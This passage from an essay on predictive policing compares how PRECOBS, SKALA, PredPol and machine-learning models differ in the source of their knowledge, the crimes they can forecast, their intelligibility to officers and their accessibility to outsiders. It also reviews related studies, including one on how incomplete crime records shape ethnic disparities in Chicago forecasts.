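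His standard is sensible but harder to apply than it sounds. The cases used for testing usually come from the same police records as the training data. A forest that passes the test for drug crime may only be predicting where officers will look for drugs. Berk points out that police mostly go where residents call them, which is a fair answer for burglary but not for offences that officers discover themselves. Good results also show only that a pattern has lasted so far. In SKALA, the influence of some variables changed with the season and from one police district to another. If nobody knows why a pattern exists, the police may not notice that it has ended until the forecasts start to fail.

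The Landeskriminalamt NRW reports that the probability of burglary in SKALA's selected quarters was often three to four times as high as in other quarters of the same district. The forecasts were clearly better than choosing quarters at random, but by Berk's own standard they would have to beat the hotspot map or the experienced officer they are supposed to replace.

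## What the kind of model changes, and how scholars have used the argument

Someone who judges forecasts only by their results has little reason to care what kind of knowledge they come from. Hälterlein gives other reasons. The abstract of *Epistemologies of predictive policing* names genesis, scope, intelligibility and accessibility as the respects in which the source matters, but does not set out the argument step by step. A reconstruction might look like this:

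1. Predictive models draw on different sources of knowledge, namely criminological theory, natural science or patterns in data.
2. The source affects which crimes a model can forecast and what reasons anyone can give for a forecast.
3. Critics therefore have to know which kind of model they are dealing with, since an objection to one kind may miss another.

Mixed systems such as SKALA do not refute the first premise, because each part can still have its own source. The second premise is more doubtful. The abstract lists the effects without matching them to the three epistemologies, so the matching in the table is a reconstruction.

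| | Mathematical social science | Social physics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis | Criminology supplies the forecasting rule | Criminology may explain the formula but did not supply it | Criminology may help to choose the data |
| Scope | Offences with a usable theory of how offenders behave | Offences that cluster in place and time | Any offence with enough records |
| Intelligibility | A reason about offenders | A sum of contributions from earlier crimes | A score from many interacting variables |
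| Accessibility | Easy to follow, if disclosed | Fairly easy to follow, if disclosed | Often hard to follow, even if disclosed |

### Is criminology still needed?

PRECOBS confirms the standing of criminology because its forecasts depend on a theory about burglars. It also confirms what the police already thought. In *Vorhersagen und Entscheiden*, a German article on forecasts and police decisions, Egbert, Esposito and Heimstädt (2021) point out that the near-repeat idea had guided officers' burglary work, at least implicitly, before PRECOBS existed.

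SKALA's staff used more criminology but gave it a smaller role, mainly to guide the choice of data. They kept only the seven theories for which they had data or could buy it. The data they bought from a geomarketing company included whether a household had two incomes and no children, which was relevant because such a home is probably empty during the day.

Theory can also come after the forecast. For *Coded Governance*, a geography dissertation, Lally (2018) interviewed seven people involved in developing or selling predictive policing software in the US and Britain. If a machine-learning program links wind to fewer assaults, developers reason that people stay indoors when it is windy, and if it links heat to burglary, that people leave their windows open. Such explanations add little to criminology, because someone could also have explained the opposite result. If hot days had fewer burglaries,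 for example, they could have said that people sit outside and watch the street.

Social physics has brought other sciences' vocabulary into police work. In nearly every interview Lally conducted, developers described crime in medical terms, as a contagion that requires a "dosage" of officers. The aftershock formula can't be used to work out how long a patrol should last. The usual dose of 11 to 15 minutes comes from a 1995 study by Christopher Koper, and one developer worried that so much practice now relied on this one study.

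### Which crimes the forecasts cover

A program based on a theory about professional burglars is limited to their crimes. Egbert and colleagues argue that PRECOBS cannot easily be adapted to other offences for this reason. Violence is especially difficult because it often escalates out of a situation and follows no comparable plan. The aftershock formula has no such limit, and PredPol offered forecasts for vehicle theft, robbery, assault, gun violence and drunk driving. In this respect, the second premise is well supported.

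But people also decide which records a program uses, whatever kind of model it contains. An objection to Lum and Isaac's test of PredPol's algorithm on Oakland drug crimes was that PredPol did not use drug or arrest data. Lally found that developers preferred crimes reported by the public and calls for help, because arrests partly reflect where officers go. Those records have gaps too, because people without insurance have less reason to report a burglary and people who distrust the police are less likely to call them.

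Jiang, Liberatore and Preece (2026), in *How crime data incompleteness shapes ethnic disparities in predictive policing*, studied how gaps in crime records affect forecasts. They used Chicago's records of eight types of crime from 2022 to 2024 and HAGEN, a neural network that can connect areas with similar crime patterns even if they are far apart. They trained it on data up to May 2024, validated it on the summer months, and had it forecast whether each type of crime would occur in each of the city's 77 community areas from September to December.

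They then deleted records at random and repeated the forecasts. In the nine least diverse areas, where more than 90 percent of residents belong to the same ethnic group, they removed 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the records. In separate runs, they removed half or all of the records from areas with a Hispanic, Black, white or Asian majority. That gave them 12 settings to compare with the full data.

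When HAGEN forecast a crime that the police had not recorded, Jiang and colleagues counted this as possible over-policing. When it missed a recorded crime, they counted this as possible under-policing. They weighted each error by the number of residents from each ethnic group in the area. For example, a false forecast of robbery in an area with 8,000 Black residents and 2,000 others would add 8,000 to the over-policing total for Black residents and a combined 2,000 to the totals for the other groups. They then calculated each group's share of all such errors.

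When records were missing from areas with a Black majority, Black residents' share of possible over-policing generally fell and their share of possible under-policing rose. The same happened to Hispanic and white residents when records were missing from the areas where they were the majority, but removing records from the Asian-majority area changed little. Black residents' shares shifted most overall. Lum and Isaac had warned that too many records from a neighbourhood could bring too many police, whereas the danger here is that residents of areas where crimes go unrecorded will get too little help.

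The differences between groups are hard to interpret, though. Chicago has 28 areas with a Black majority and only one with an Asian majority, so the deletions affected much more of the city in the first case than in the second. And because the shares add up to 100 percent, a fall in one group's share means a rise for the rest. Jiang and colleagues also caution that real gaps are not random and that Chicago's records were already incomplete before the deletions.

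They tested only one machine-learning model, so their results cannot show whether missing records affect all three kinds of model alike. The way the models work suggests that the effects differ. In PRECOBS, an unreported burglary produces no alert, so the neighbourhood misses a week of extra patrols. The loss lasts longer only if so many burglaries go unreported that the developers leave the district off their map.

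In the aftershock model, missing records also lower the background rate. The map cell in the earlier example has a background rate of 0.02 burglaries a day, and a burglary three days ago adds 0.022, for a total of 0.042. If residents report only half of all burglaries, the estimated background rate falls to about 0.01. The total is then 0.032 if someone reported the recent burglary and 0.01 if nobody did. The cell may therefore drop off the patrol map even in weeks when residents report every burglary.

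A random forest might partly make up for the missing records, because it can use income or the distance to a motorway junction to match the cell to others with many burglaries. It might also spread the error to similar cells, if it learns from the incomplete records that they are safe. Incomplete records are therefore a problem for all three kinds of model, but a department can't use a test of one kind to predict how another will behave.

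### What a forecast means to the police

Egbert and colleagues compare PRECOBS and SKALA by whether the people who pass on and act on forecasts can feel that they know the reasons for them. PRECOBS does well on this measure because it uses one theory and a few facts about each burglary, and because its forecasts fit what officers already know. SKALA uses decision trees to combine about 15 million police case records with the purchased data. Egbert and colleagues consider its forecasts much less intelligible, even though SKALA is based on more theories.

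An officer can explain one theory in a sentence, but once an algorithm has combined variables from seven theories, the officer may not be able to say which of them accounts for this week's forecast. This complicates a simple version of the second premise, that more criminology makes a forecast more meaningful.

However, there is little evidence about SKALA's users. Egbert and colleagues expect its forecasts to puzzle officers at times, but they call for fieldwork on how police organisations deal with unintelligible forecasts. SKALA's forecasts may also be easier to explain than Egbert and colleagues assume, if the final step is a linear regression.

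There is better evidence that police want reasons. A person responsible for introducing PRECOBS recalled being told at first that officers needed only a map, not an explanation of how the forecast was made. The police replied that this would not satisfy someone with 30 years in the job. Another official said that the near-repeat approach was widely accepted because it could be explained, but that it was not yet known whether it was any good. Police can therefore come to trust a forecast because they understand it, before anyone knows whether it is reliable.

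A forecast can also be useless to the person who receives it. A developer told Lally about riding along with an officer who ignored the forecasts he didn't understand and saw no need to follow the others, because they showed him what he already knew.

Officers can add their own reasons even when a forecast comes with a clear one. PRECOBS alerts don't mention ethnicity, but Egbert and colleagues report that patrols responding to them paid particular attention to Eastern Europeans. The police who set up checkpoints in response to the random forest's forecasts did much the same. A critic concerned about ethnic profiling would have to look at the patrols, whichever model the police used.

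Reasons matter more when police have to choose what to do. According to Egbert and colleagues, preventive police work depends on some idea of cause and effect, since officers choose measures they expect to reduce crime. A machine-learning forecast may be accurate without providing one. In the Netherlands, a new group of intelligence officers translated such forecasts into terms police managers could use, without knowing exactly how the software had produced the forecasts. The reasons managers received may therefore have been the intelligence officers' own, unrelated to the forecasts.

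### Who can look inside the system

Accessibility depends less on the kind of model than the table suggests. The aftershock formula fits on one line, but e-flux's *This Is a Story About Nerds and Cops* describes PredPol's algorithms as proprietary. According to Lally, companies keep such algorithms secret to protect their competitive advantage. SKALA is more complicated, but the police who built it can inspect it.

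The kind of model matters once its owner discloses it, so a demand for disclosure would achieve much more with PredPol than with a large neural network. With PredPol's code and data, an outsider could have recalculated a forecast and seen how much each earlier burglary contributed to it. An outsider given a large neural network could repeat the calculation and still be unable to explain the result.

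Developers sometimes withhold information from officers for other reasons. One company removed the statistics from the boxes on its maps because it feared that officers would treat a high likelihood of crime as grounds for stopping people. A developer told Lally that even in the riskiest areas, the chance of a crime during the short time set aside for a patrol was usually no more than one or two percent. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), the US Supreme Court let police count a person's presence in a "high crime area" towards reasonable suspicion. When Lally wrote in 2018, no court had settled whether a forecast could make a place a "high crime area". Withholding information may reduce misuse of a forecast, but it also makes it harder for officers to question the forecast.

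### Does the choice of algorithm matter?

One developer told Lally that "it makes almost no difference which algorithm you use" and that what mattered was how the police turned forecasts into plans. Lally used the remark as the title of a 2022 article but does not fully agree with it. *Coded Governance* argues that the choice of model affects what police can learn about a city and has consequences for privacy, transparency and social justice.

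Field trials give the developer some support. According to R Street's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a randomised trial in Shreveport found no meaningful drop in property crime from a statistical model that the police department built itself. Jiang and colleagues cite a trial in Montevideo in which an American system did not reduce crime significantly more than local analysts did. Neither trial compared kinds of model, so they can't show that all kinds work equally well, but they also provide no evidence that a different algorithm would have prevented more crime.

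Lally argues in the 2022 article that predictive policing is modular. Police can plug the software into their existing work, and its developers see little of what happens next. This separation lets developers deflect criticism of policing from their programs. It also lets users change a program's purpose. One developer described how US immigration authorities could use forecasts of robberies against undocumented immigrants, who are often targets because they carry cash, to find the immigrants. That danger would be the same with any of the three kinds of model.

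The best reply to the developer is that forecasts have uses besides preventing crime. Two programs that send out the same patrol still differ in how they help the police choose between patrols and better locks, extend the software to another offence, or find out why the forecasts have stopped working. Risk terrain modelling, for example, is used to find features of places that are associated with crime. If it linked violence to petrol stations, the police could do something about the stations. The aftershock formula might mark the same streets, but it would give the police no reason to consider petrol stations.

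This reply works only if the police ask such questions. Egbert and Esposito found that local officers often did nothing in response to a forecast, and the developer is probably right about those places.

### How other scholars have used the article

Of the works discussed here, Kilis and colleagues make the most substantial use of Hälterlein's article. They cite it for the difference between forecasts about places and forecasts about people, for the borrowing from epidemiology and earthquake theory, and for the idea that machine-learning models work the same way whatever they predict. They also list it as one of only four suggested readings.

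In their conclusion, however, Kilis and colleagues reduce Hälterlein's three epistemologies to two: theory-driven predictions and models that are not specific to what they predict. Social physics is no longer a separate category, which is a loss because the aftershock model has something in common with each of the others. It is about as easy to explain as PRECOBS, but its formula is no more specific to crime than a random forest is. Kilis and colleagues also think people tend to play down the role of human analysts to keep the algorithmic approach separate from the theory-driven one.

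Other works on the subject use the article less or not at all. Egbert and Esposito's 2024 study cites it only in a list of references, which does not show that the argument influenced them. Egbert, Esposito and Heimstädt do not cite it, although their contrast between PRECOBS and SKALA covers much of the same material. Jiang and colleagues review many studies of fairness in predictive policing without mentioning it.

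Lally divides the field differently, into near-repeat models, risk terrain models and machine learning. PRECOBS and PredPol would both count as near-repeat models, because Lally's scheme sorts programs by the pattern they use rather than by where their rules come from. It would be more useful for a police chief who wants to know which crimes a program can forecast, while Hälterlein's is more useful for someone who wants to know what justifies the forecast.

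Kilis and colleagues' chapter also suggests reading *Predictive policing and the politics of patterns*, a 2019 article by Mareile Kaufmann, Simon Egbert and Matthias Leese. It describes four styles of identifying patterns, each with its own way of reasoning about crime. Kaufmann, Egbert and Leese share Hälterlein's view that forecasts don't all follow one logic, but they argue that the differences become hard to see once a program presents its result as a pattern. In Hälterlein's account, some kinds of model let professionals understand the system they rely on. PRECOBS fits both views, because its operators could usually see the reason for an alert, while the local station mainly received a map.
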